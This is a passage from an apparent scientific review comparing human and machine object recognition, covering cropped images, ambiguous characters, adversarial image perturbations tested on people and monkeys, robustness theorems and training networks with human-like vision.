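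Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) applied Ullman's procedure to video in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*. They cropped 36 clips of people working in kitchens, filmed from the worker's point of view, and asked 4,360 online participants to type the action, such as "close" or "pour", and the object involved. At the last crop, human accuracy fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action. The change in confidence of Side4Video, a network built on a vision transformer, ranged from a 2-point rise to a 19-point fall.

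People again determined where the crops stopped, so the smaller drop for the network is not surprising. The more useful result is that people and the network relied on different parts of the scene. When people stopped recognising an action, the crop had typically removed much of the object in the worker's hands. The network lost about as much of that object when it succeeded as when it failed, and its failures depended more on losing the surroundings. In one clip of someone putting something down, the network misclassified the action as "close" when a crop kept most of the hand and object but removed 96% of the other objects. It classified the action correctly from a different crop that kept only 3% of the handled object but most of the surroundings. A small crop can therefore change a network's judgement without changing a person's, or the reverse.

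### When one stroke separates two characters

A small detail can determine which letter or digit people read, even when the whole character is visible. Adding a short bar to a C makes it a G, and adding a stroke to an F makes it an E. Writing systems reuse a few simple strokes, so many characters look alike, and readers learn which details matter. An O in an ornate typeface may look very different from an ordinary O, but people still read it as an O.

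Haraguchi (2026), in *Shape vs. Context*, measured where people switch between two such neighbours, the Japanese characters ソ ("so") and ン ("n"), which differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. He used an image generator to produce a series of 15 images leading from "so" to "n" in each of ten fonts, and 30 people labelled them all. The share who answered "n" rose smoothly along the series to nearly 100%. Two vision-language models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same trend but levelled off at a lower share, and GPT-5.1 moved back towards "so" at the end of the series, where the image looked most like "n".

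Neighbouring letters can influence how people read an ambiguous character. Haraguchi took the image that had divided people about equally, placed it in whole words, such as the Japanese for "wine", and asked about 390 people to choose a reading. Most chose the reading that made a familiar word. The models' answers also shifted with the word, though not always as much as people's or in the same direction. In terms of the odds, the neighbouring letters supply a large likelihood ratio when the shape supplies one of about 1.

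### Digits that people relabel and networks do not

A network trained to ignore small changes may also ignore those that make people see a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues, who turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, made such images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their program searched for an image of a different digit that closely matched the original after slight shifts and rotations. It then made the original more like that image, either by replacing a few pixels or by changing any number of pixels by up to a fixed amount. One researcher also redrew digits by hand within the same limits, choosing the changes that seemed most likely to change which digit people saw.

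Forty people each labelled 100 images of digits, half of them unaltered. The participants agreed unanimously on 98 of the study's 100 unaltered images. The table shows how often at least 70% of participants chose the same new digit for a changed image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Change | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels replaced, by program | 55% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
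| Each pixel changed by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful few-pixel changes altered 26 pixels on average, about 3% of the image. At the limit of 0.4, the researcher succeeded more than twice as often as the program, presumably because a person knows which strokes distinguish one digit from another.

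Tramèr's team then tested networks on the digits that people had relabelled. After few-pixel changes, an ordinary ResNet-18's answers matched people's new labels 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a network designed to resist such changes. After changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the ordinary network's answers matched 33% of the time, and those of a network trained to resist changes of that size never matched. The network with a mathematical guarantee against changes of up to 0.4 kept its original label for 96 of the 100 digits that the program had altered. That is an excellent result by the usual measure, but the network's answers matched people's for only 63% of those digits.

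Training can cause this error because distance between images does not match difference in meaning. Suppose adding a stroke that turns a 3 into a 5 is a change of size 4, and harmlessly thickening the lines is a change of size 6. A network trained to keep its label for all changes up to size 5 has to keep the label 3 after the stroke is added. A network trained only up to size 3 can change its label for the stroke, but may also change it when the lines get thicker. No single limit works for both changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that designing a distance measure without this problem would be as hard as solving the recognition task itself.

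A crude defence for pure black-and-white digits is to round every pixel to the nearer of the two values, which removes any change of up to 0.4. This makes a network perfectly stable against changes within that limit, but it also prevents the network from detecting anything someone draws using such changes.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem, because the standard digits are clean and centred, and few are close to a different digit. A network can do well on them by using simple properties that remain after large changes. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good clue to an 8 in this set, though it has little to do with what makes an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing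 controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) found a similar side effect outside vision. Training networks to ignore irrelevant changes to a graph also made them miss some changes that altered the correct answer.

These digits are much simpler than photographs, and Tramèr's team chose them because they were the only images on which networks could then resist large changes. For photographs, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) computed large changes that left a ResNet-152's label intact, and used CLIP as a stand-in for human viewers. CLIP's accuracy fell to 33% on the changed images, compared with 61% under random noise of the same size. The experiment shows that two networks can label the same changed image differently, but it is weaker evidence about people.

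### An extra leg

A network can also miss a detail that people notice, even when the detail does not change how people categorise the object. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added one leg to pictures of familiar animals and asked five vision-language models to count the legs. The models answered correctly about 2% of the time, although they had counted correctly in all the unaltered pictures. An extra leg does not change what kind of animal is pictured, so the models' mistake was about the number of legs, not the category.

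The models' vision encoders, which process the image, apparently encoded the missing leg, because a simple classifier given their output got 95% of the leg counts right. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model's knowledge that dogs have four legs overrode the visual evidence. On the whole set of tasks, which also included logos, flags and board games, people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, while the models averaged 17%.

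Models from early 2025 showed that gap. By October 2026, the best model on this benchmark scored 83.6%, according to AnotherWrapper (2026). The cause also varies by model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered classic visual illusions in ways obvious to people and found that many models still gave the answer to the original. In GPT-5, memory seemed to override the visual input, but in the Qwen models visual processing itself seemed to be the limit.

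### Everyday categories and fine ones

Rosch's group observed that members of an everyday category tend to share a common shape. Two *fine* categories within it, such as two species of bird, therefore usually have much the same parts in much the same arrangement and differ only in smaller details. The downy woodpecker and the hairy woodpecker have nearly identical black-and-white plumage, and in a photograph that gives no sense of scale, the best clue is often the bill, which is much shorter in the downy. Shortening the bill in a picture of a hairy woodpecker could change a birdwatcher's answer to downy, although everyone would still call it a bird.

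Individual faces are the fine categories people know best. In *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), people compared pairs of photographs and judged whether they showed the same person. Accuracy fell with resolution, to 35.9% for pairs that included a face with only five pixels between the eyes. At that resolution the eyes and mouth are almost gone, but the hair, ears and outline of the head may remain, and these are often enough to show that the picture contains a face.

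A network that recognizes everyday objects well may be poor at finer distinctions. In *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, people and marmosets learned to tell two computer-generated faces apart despite changes in angle, size, lighting and background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 92.5% at choosing between two everyday objects, about as well as people, but only 59% on the two faces, where guessing would give 50%.

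Convolutional networks trained on everyday objects were largely unaffected when an animal's head was above the wrong legs, but networks trained on faces are sensitive to the arrangement of features. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) tested networks that had learned to identify individuals. They moved the eyes apart or changed the distance between nose and mouth in some pictures, and replaced the eyes or mouth with someone else's in others. Both kinds of change altered the networks' internal responses, and changes in spacing altered them more. A convolutional network can evidently learn to use the spacing of a few small features when the correct answer depends on it, although the size of a change in its internal responses does not show whether it would name a different person.

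The difference between fine and everyday categories also complicates comparisons between people and ImageNet networks. ImageNet has many labels for dog breeds, so training rewards a network for using details such as coat and ear shape, which a person asked only to identify a "dog" can ignore. Adding the breed scores into a single "dog" score afterwards does not change which details the network learned to use. Some of its sensitivity to a new surface or a ragged edge may therefore come from training on finer categories than people use in these experiments.

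## Changes computed to mislead human observers

A crop, a single stroke or a shorter bill can change what people recognise when the image contains little other evidence. A clear photograph of a whole animal contains plenty of evidence, and researchers long assumed that no small computed change could make people see something else in it. They had rarely tested this because such changes are much harder to compute for a person than for a network.

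### Guessing a network's wrong answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that networks had labelled strangely and asked them to guess the network's label. Most of the images in the early experiments were "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless to people but that AlexNet confidently labels as a familiar object. In the first experiment, people saw 48 of these patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a label chosen at random from the other 47. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%.

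A later experiment used real photographs with a patch of computed noise near a corner, covering about 2% of the picture. The noise had made a network label a daisy as a jaguar and a subway train as a milk can. People chose between the network's label and a random one, and for all 22 photographs they picked the network's label more often than chance. The noise sometimes looked like a tiny version of the object in the network's label.

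These results do not show that people mistook the daisy for a jaguar. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing it is one. The label a network has to pick cannot show this difference, and neither could people's responses in these experiments.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that even this agreement was weak. In two of the earlier experiments, people had chosen among all 48 labels, and Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. But chance is one match in 48 images, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would also have "agreed" with the network. The average participant matched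 it on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half the images.

The agreement also depended on which labels people could choose from. AlexNet labels one pattern, a bright orange curve, a "volcano". People can easily prefer "volcano" to three random labels, but "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" suit an orange curve about as well. People picked the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% of the time with well-matched ones, while guessing would give 25%. The network stayed more than 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available. Dujmović and colleagues then tried patterns to which nearly all of ten networks gave the same label. With well-matched alternatives, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than they would have by guessing.

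People therefore seem to notice a colour or curve that the pattern shares with the named object and use it to rule out unlikely labels. Zhou and Firestone had suggested that people miss fainter changes only because human eyes are less sharp than a network's input. Dujmović and colleagues reply that many misleading images rely on features that people can see but ignore. Neither study shows whether a computed change can make people miscategorise an object they would otherwise recognise.

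### A slight bias in people's own answers

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had already tested this with photographs. They computed each change to mislead ten convolutional networks at once, because a change that misleads many networks is more likely to mislead another system. They also blurred the networks' input the way human vision blurs towards the edge of the visual field, so the change could not depend on detail that people would miss.

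Thirty-eight people chose between two labels for each picture: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks. The alteration could shift each color value by up to 32 steps out of 255, or about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large enough to notice. If every color value in a 224 by 224 image shifted by that much, the L2 norm of the alteration would be about 49.

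Any visible pattern might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed photographs with the same pattern upside down. The upside-down pattern had almost no effect on two networks that were not used to compute the changes. People made more mistakes with the pattern upright than upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with the same design and numbers of participants, and reports a difference in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points.

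In another condition, neither answer was correct. People might see an airplane that the program had altered to look more like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the program's target category more than half the time. A pattern that only spoiled the picture would not favour either answer, so this result is better evidence that the patterns carry some information about the category. The bias was reliable only in people's faster answers.

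Elsayed and colleagues did not claim to mislead people who had unlimited time. But in an untimed version of the cat and dog task, Veerabadran and colleagues found errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. They warn that such a large change may hide a part of the animal that viewers need to identify it, such as its muzzle, while the flipped pattern in the controls falls somewhere else.

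To avoid this problem, they ran three further experiments with smaller changes and no time limit. Nearly 1,200 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a given category. In one experiment, the photograph did not show anything from that category. People might be asked, for example, which version of a photograph without a cat was more cat-like. The program had altered one version to make networks more likely to answer "cat". The other version had the same pattern of changes, flipped from left to right. Both versions showed the original object equally, so people could not use it to choose between them.

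The largest change to any pixel value ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255, or 0.008 to 0.063 of the full range. On average, people picked the version the networks favoured about 54% of the time in one experiment and 56% in the other two, compared with 50% by chance. The bias grew with the size of the change. It also appeared when one version was altered towards "elephant" and the other towards "clock", so people were not just choosing the less damaged picture. Veerabadran and colleagues report that networks that rely more on shape agree better with people on such images.

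Such a bias is much weaker than a changed category judgement. If 100 people compare the two versions, about 56 choose the cat-like one, instead of the 50 expected by chance, and probably none of them thinks that it shows a cat. As a rough illustration, suppose the evidence in a photograph favours its true category over "cat" by a million to one. A change that multiplies the odds in favour of "cat" by 56/44 would still leave the true category favoured by about 790,000 to one. The experiments show only that people are slightly sensitive to patterns that strongly affect networks.

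### Training a network on its own mistakes

The changes in these studies came from networks with ordinary or nearly ordinary training, which are sensitive to faint patterns that people hardly use. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity. At each step, a program takes a training image, searches for the small change that most harms the network's answer, and adjusts the network to give the correct label anyway. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as

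minimise over network settings: average over images of [largest loss(image + change, correct label)]

The loss is a number that rises as the network gives the correct label a lower score. The program searches for the change that produces the largest loss within a fixed size limit. It usually starts from a small random change, then repeatedly shifts the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss fastest. After each shift, it scales or trims the total change if it exceeds the limit. With ten shifts, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

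This makes the network rely less on faint patterns. If a change within the limit can reverse a pattern, the search will reverse it during training, and a network that depends on the pattern will keep making mistakes. The network has to give more weight to features that survive the change. To alter its answer after training, a program must weaken those features or add new ones, and people are more likely to use such features too.

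Researchers can use a trained network to compute changes larger than the size limit used in training. For example, they can train a network to resist changes up to an L2 size of 3 and then use it to search for changes of size 30. In the experiments that follow, researchers use the trained network mainly to find changes that might affect a brain.

### Pushing single sites in a monkey's brain

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested computed image changes on neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late area of the visual pathway. They fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict activity at 21 recording sites. For each site, they used this model to compute changes to photographs that should raise or lower activity as much as possible, then showed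 the monkey the original and altered photographs for 100 milliseconds each. They used the recordings to improve the model and repeated the procedure over six days.

To compare neurons with units in a network, they divided the effect of a change by the normal spread of responses:

sensitivity = average change in response ÷ standard deviation of responses to unaltered photographs

In an ordinary ResNet-50, computed image changes shifted a unit's response by more than ten times its normal spread. The monkey's neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive to changes of the same size, and units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. The monkey's figures are minimum estimates because the researchers calculated its image changes using an imperfect model of its neurons, whereas they could calculate the networks' changes directly. For the smallest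 changes, the measured effect on the monkey's sites grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the model improved.

Those smallest changes had an L2 size of 1, which is smaller than changing one black pixel to white. At a size of 10, the altered photographs could make a site fire faster than its favourite category did. Across seventeen sites, firing averaged 310 spikes per second for altered photographs from categories that normally drew weak responses, such as dogs at one site, compared with 216 for the sites' favourite categories. Yet the altered photographs usually did not look like the favourite category.

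The monkey did not have to name anything, so these results do not show that it would have miscategorised the pictures. Guo and colleagues also computed a separate change for each site, while a category judgement presumably depends on many neurons together, so a change that strongly affects one site may hardly affect the judgement. The experiment does rule out the idea that neurons this late in the visual pathway barely respond to changes this small.

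### Changing the category that people report

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether image changes computed with adversarially trained networks also alter human category judgements. They used photographs from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph, they computed nine changes using a ResNet-50. One drove the network away from the correct category, and the other eight each targeted a different incorrect category. The four versions of this network had the same design but different training. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 10.

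The 119 participants saw each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds and then clicked one of the nine category names. The researchers varied the size of the changes and focused on those up to an L2 size of 30. They had estimated that random changes in this range leave human judgements intact.

Changes from the ordinary network barely affected people's answers, even at a size of 30. When the changes came from the network with a training limit of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. Both sets of changes had the same maximum size, so the difference came from their direction.

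Someone who saw no recognisable animal and guessed among nine names would miss the original category 8 times out of 9, or 89% of the time. The 90% figure therefore shows that the change removed nearly all of the original category's advantage, but not that people saw a different animal.

The changes aimed at a chosen category are better evidence of that. With changes of size 30, people picked the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Networks with training limits of 3 and 10 both produced this effect. Control images blended each photograph with a real one from the intended category, within the same size limit. People chose that category no more often for these images than for unaltered photographs.

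The results were similar for other starting pictures. People chose the intended category 51% of the time for new photographs of the same kinds of animal, and 55% for assorted pictures from the internet and social media. They chose it 70% of the time when the starting picture was pure visual noise, although the resulting images were often unconvincing for some categories. So people may choose "frog" because an image looks more like a frog than like the other eight options, without seeing it as a frog, and asking them to name the image freely would have been a stricter test.

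Showing the images for anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on the very brief displays that Elsayed's team used. People were still more stable than the networks. A change had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as it affected a second adversarially trained network, which was not used to compute the change.

The changes extend across the picture, and viewers can often see them. The experiment is therefore much more relevant to how people respond to low-norm changes than to how they respond to a change in one place, such as a sticker or a chipped edge. It did not require the changes to stay inside a small region, so it gives no estimate of how well a confined change would mislead people.

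People who answer "cat" to an altered dog are also not necessarily mistaken. If the program has painted in enough of a cat, "cat" may be the right answer, just as "pineapple" was when a pineapple replaced Tramèr's goldfinch. Elsayed and colleagues raised this problem in 2018, but they could call their participants' answers errors because people with more time still saw the original animal. When longer viewing does not restore the original answer, researchers can no longer use human judgement as the independent standard and can rely only on how the image was made. Gaziv's result is therefore firm evidence that a low-norm change can alter human category judgements, whether or not the new judgements count as wrong.

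### Small pictures that people also mislabel

The same problem affects the tests used to rank networks. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on the 32 by 32 pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, using adversarial training and a very large number of synthetic pictures. They tested it with a standard set of attacks that could shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or 0.031 of the full range. Under attack, the network labelled 73.7% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, a record at the time.

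Three people from the research team labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that the network had got wrong, and later labelled the originals. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the altered versions. The researchers estimated that the three would average 90.5% accuracy on the whole altered set, assuming they labelled all the other pictures in it correctly. This implies that they labelled only about 64% of the 2,629 altered pictures correctly.

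The team combined the three people's answers with those of GPT-4, a vision-language model, to decide which altered pictures still showed their original category. A picture passed if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. There were 727 pictures that failed. For 39% of these (roughly 280), most of the people had given the same wrong answer as the network. Most of the rest were too unclear to recognise.

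The study was small, and its participants knew its purpose. They also saw the altered pictures first, which may have made the originals easier. Such tiny photographs also have little detail to spare. The program aimed every change at the network, so the 90.5% does not estimate how well people would resist changes computed to mislead them. Even so, the result suggests that a perfect score on this test would require a network to keep some labels that people would reject. After removing the 727 pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 79.5% for the network and an estimated 96.5% for people.

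### Every classifier has nearby images with other labels

There is also a mathematical argument that no observer can be completely stable. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) considers every possible image of a given size, including those that look like television static. A classifier is any fixed rule that gives each image a label, and a class is the set of images that share a label. The paper's theorem applies to every class that contains at most half of all possible images.

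For a square image n pixels wide and any positive number c, less than a fraction

2e^(−2c²)

of such a class can keep its label under *every* change of up to cn + 2 pixels. To cover all but 1% of the class, set this fraction to 0.01, which gives c ≈ 1.63. For an image 224 pixels wide, the number of pixels is then

1.63 × 224 + 2 ≈ 367

For at least 99% of the images in the class, changing at most 367 pixels (0.7% of the picture) can produce an image with a different label. Those pixels would fill a square of about 19 by 19, but they may lie anywhere in the image, so the theorem does not guarantee that changing a single patch of that size can change the label.

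A second theorem covers changes to any number of pixels. With three colours and 256 possible levels for each value, an L2 size of about 6.3 is enough for the same 99%, which is about a fifth of the size that Gaziv's team allowed. A change of this size, spread evenly, would shift each value by about 0.016, or four steps out of 255.

A very simple classifier shows why such neighbours exist. Suppose it adds up all 150,528 values in an image, each from 0 to 1, and labels the image "bright" if the total is at least half the maximum and "dark" otherwise. Most possible images look like random static, in which high and low values nearly cancel out, so about 99% of all possible images have a total within 290 of the halfway point, 75,264. Raising or lowering half the values by 1/255 changes the total by about 295, so a tiny change can switch the label of nearly every possible image.

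A photograph can be much further from the boundary. If its average brightness is 45% of the maximum, its total is about 7,500 below the halfway point. To reach the other label, every value would have to rise by 0.05, a change with an L2 size of about 19. Photographs make up such a small share of all possible images that a statement true of 99% of images can be false for every photograph.

The theorem also applies to people, if their answers follow a fixed rule. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who labels each image on a screen or leaves it unlabelled, while a computer permanently stores the answer. If the person leaves most static unlabelled, labelled images make up less than half of all possible images. Changing at most 367 pixels would then be enough to turn at least 99% of the labelled images into ones that the person would leave unlabelled.

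Most of those labelled images would look nothing like photographs. Dai and Gifford illustrate a small but meaningful change by drawing a parachute in a few thin lines over random static. A line across the picture takes only about n pixels, the scale in the theorem, and people recognise the parachute at once. Erasing the lines leaves static with no label. It is much less surprising that a few hundred pixels can remove a faint drawing than that they could turn a clear photograph of a dog into a cat.

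The theorem also does not help anyone find the neighbouring image. The proof counts images to show that a class cannot be large enough to surround most of its members, but it does not identify which pixels to change. The neighbour may itself be unnatural, and its label may be "none" instead of another object. The result rules out perfect stability over all possible images, but it does not establish how stable people are with the pictures they normally see.

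### What would count as a human adversarial example

For networks, an adversarial change usually means a change within a small size limit that makes a network mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. In the targeted version, someone picks the wrong label in advance. Wichmann and Geirhos apply the same definition to people and add that the method must work for arbitrary images and categories. Their full definition excludes most visual illusions, which depend on a particular arrangement of shapes, as well as pictures that are already hard or ambiguous.

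Their proposed test, with the bananas and the crocodile, allows a shift of at most 0.01 in any value and requires direct viewing for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. The studies compare with it as follows.

| Study | Largest shift in any value (0 to 1) | Viewing time | What the change affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone | Varied, often plainly visible | No limit | Guesses about a network's label |
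| Elsayed and colleagues | 0.125 to 0.157 | 63 or 71 ms | Choices between two similar categories |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, paired images | 0.008 to 0.063 | No limit | Which version looked more like a category |
| Guo and colleagues | No limit on single values; L2 of 1 to 10 | 100 ms | Activity at sites in a monkey's brain |
| Gaziv and colleagues | At least 0.077 when the L2 size is 30 | 200 ms | Reported category, out of nine |
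| Bartoldson and colleagues | 0.031 | Not stated | Reported category of tiny pictures |

Elsayed's experiment has several limitations besides the size of the change. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that people were right only about 75% of the time even without an adversarial change, that the paired categories were closely related, and that the pictures extended well beyond the centre of gaze. These conditions help detect a small effect, but results obtained under them are weak evidence of how people recognise a clear picture.

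Veerabadran's smallest changes are within the limit of 0.01, and people could look for as long as they wanted. But they were comparing two versions of a picture, and a preference of a few points doesn't mean they put the picture in a different category. Bartoldson's participants did report wrong categories, but the pictures were very small and the limit was about three times as high.

Gaziv's experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions. It used ordinary photographs, long enough displays and categories as different as a primate and a crab, and most people reported the target category. But its changes were too large. At an L2 size of 30, at least one pixel value must shift by 0.077 or more, nearly eight times the limit. The categories were also all animals, so even the most different of them share features such as eyes and legs, which bananas and crocodiles do not.

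None of these studies therefore refutes the conjecture that people are immune to changes within the 0.01 limit, but none tests it in the proposed form either. Wichmann and Geirhos do not say what share of viewers would have to answer "crocodile". With two choices, guessing would produce that answer 50% of the time, so a convincing result would need a clear majority and a comparison with the unaltered bananas.

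They expect immunity mainly because people rely on shape, and such a tiny change can hardly move an object's boundaries. This is plausible and fits the evidence that people recognise objects by their outlines and the arrangement of their parts. Past failures to mislead people are weaker support, because they depend on the method used to search for changes. At an L2 size of 30, people had seemed almost completely stable when the changes were computed with an ordinary network, but changes of the same size computed with adversarially trained networks altered most of people's answers.

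## Networks given features of human vision

If outlines, parts and their arrangement help to keep human judgements stable, a network that learns to use them should become more stable too. Researchers can test this by giving a network one feature of human vision and leaving everything else unchanged. The network may come to favour the same cues as people. It may also become harder to mislead with a small change, but favouring those cues doesn't guarantee this.

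### Starting with an infant's eyesight

A newborn's vision is blurred, with weak contrast and little colour, and takes years to mature. Networks normally train on sharp, full-colour photographs throughout. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that simulated how human eyesight matures. They combined measurements of people's vision from birth to age 25 and used them to set how much to blur the training images and reduce their contrast and colour. All three changes faded as the simulated age rose.

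The first change was blur. For 20/600 vision, which means seeing at 20 feet the detail a normal adult sees at 600 feet, the researchers' formula gives a blur with a standard deviation of 9 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. For normal adult vision, it gives 0.3 pixels. The second change imitated an infant's poor sensitivity to contrast. A program split each picture into waves of light and dark, from broad to fine, and deleted every wave whose power fell below a threshold. The threshold started at roughly a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. The third change mixed the colour picture with a grey copy. The researchers tested all the networks on ordinary sharp pictures.

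The comparison network, a ResNet-50 with standard training on the same 1.5 million photographs of 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 0.34. Developmental training with the settings that most favoured shape raised this to 0.90, compared with about 0.96 for adults. A version tuned for accuracy reached 0.70 and labelled 65.0% of ordinary photographs correctly, slightly more than the standard network's 63.0%. A balanced version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The balanced training also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including two vision transformers.

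The team then let only some aspects of vision develop while the others stayed adult throughout.

| What developed during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Contrast made most of the difference, although earlier researchers had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong, broad waves carry an object's overall form while weak ones add mostly texture, so deleting the weak ones leaves the network little to learn from except shape. A network trained on the same stages in random order ended up with a lower shape bias than one trained on them from youngest to oldest. Each row of the table comes from a single trained network, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.44 means little, but the jump to 0.73 is hard to explain by chance.

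The balanced network was also more accurate than the standard network on damaged images. As blur increased, its accuracy fell at about the same rate as people's, while the standard network's fell much more sharply. In tests of 16 other kinds of severe damage, it was about twice as accurate as the standard network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor, for example after heavy compression.

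The network only partly resists computed changes, even very small ones. It classified about 59% of unaltered photographs correctly, but a repeated search for the most harmful change reduced this to 39%, a loss of about a third of its correct answers. The standard network's accuracy under the same search was 11%. No pixel value changed by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little for anyone to see. This maximum is a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file and a tenth of the limit within which Wichmann and Geirhos expect people to be immune.

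Lu's team also compared developmental training with adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks did well against computed changes but worse than the developmental network against what the team calls "black-box attacks". These were several kinds of random noise, so the result is more about image damage in general than about changes designed to mislead. Developmental training needed less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training.

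A harder test of shape used pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a market, arranged so that the whole scene forms the shape of a cat or a teapot. The most shape-biased developmental network named the hidden shape in 36% of the pictures, compared with 9% for a standard ResNet-50, 14% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, and 15% for GPT-4o when the researchers made it choose among the same 1,000 ImageNet labels. The developmental network still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes, which people recognise easily.

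Some evidence from people fits the idea that poor early vision is useful. Children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble perceiving how facial features are arranged, even after surgeons remove the cataracts, and Lu's team suggests that these children missed part of the usual slow development of vision. But they also missed months of patterned vision altogether, which could cause the same trouble.

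### A narrower band of detail

Infant vision removes fine detail, and adults seem to ignore much of it too. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured which levels of detail people and networks need to recognize objects. It describes detail in cycles per image, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that would fit across the picture. In an image 224 pixels wide, each pair is 8 pixels wide at 28 cycles and 4 pixels wide at 56. A doubling of cycles, such as from 28 to 56, is called an octave.

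Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. The photographs were grey and low in contrast, with noise added in one octave of spatial frequency at a time. If a little noise in one octave ruins recognition, the viewer must depend on detail at that scale. People depended on a band one octave wide, at about 28 to 56 cycles per image, the same width as the band they use to read letters. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise too coarse or too fine to impair people's recognition still disrupted the networks.

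Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias, but versions of ResNet-50 with more adversarial training had wider bands and resisted computed changes better. It is therefore unclear whether narrowing the band would make networks more stable. Subramanian and colleagues left open whether the width of the band affects shape bias or resistance to computed changes.

Three years later, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with networks from an earlier project that had learned to label photographs while also matching brain scans of people looking at pictures. Networks matched to later visual areas resisted computed changes better than networks matched to earlier ones. Matching to random signals, or to scans paired with the wrong pictures, did not help as much, so the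 improvement depended on real information from the brain. The more resistant networks also relied more on the human band (rank correlation 0.98) and on the coarsest detail, below 3.5 cycles per image (correlation 0.87).

To test whether either band was responsible, the researchers trained new networks with 30% or 50% of the pictures altered. They altered each of these pictures by scrambling the positions of the light and dark waves in every band except one.

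| Detail left intact in the altered pictures | Resistance to computed changes, compared with standard training |
|---|---|
| Human band | Worse, and worse still with more altered pictures |
| Coarsest detail | About equal or slightly better |
| Coarse detail and part of the human band | About equal or slightly better |
| Human band in some pictures, coarsest detail in others | Worse |

The networks did come to depend on the intended bands, so weak training does not explain the failure. A near-perfect correlation had been misleading about the cause. Relying on coarse detail helped a little, but networks pushed strongly towards it gained less than brain-matched networks whose reliance on it had barely changed. Shao and colleagues suggest that the brain's useful features happen to lie in these bands, and that forcing a network to rely on these bands does not make it use the right features. The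 experiment altered only training pictures, so it did not test the effect of building a filter into the network.

Such a filter can make a network's mistakes more like people's even without retraining. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test pictures before giving them to a large CLIP network. They measured how often the network and people failed on the same pictures, corrected for chance:

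error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

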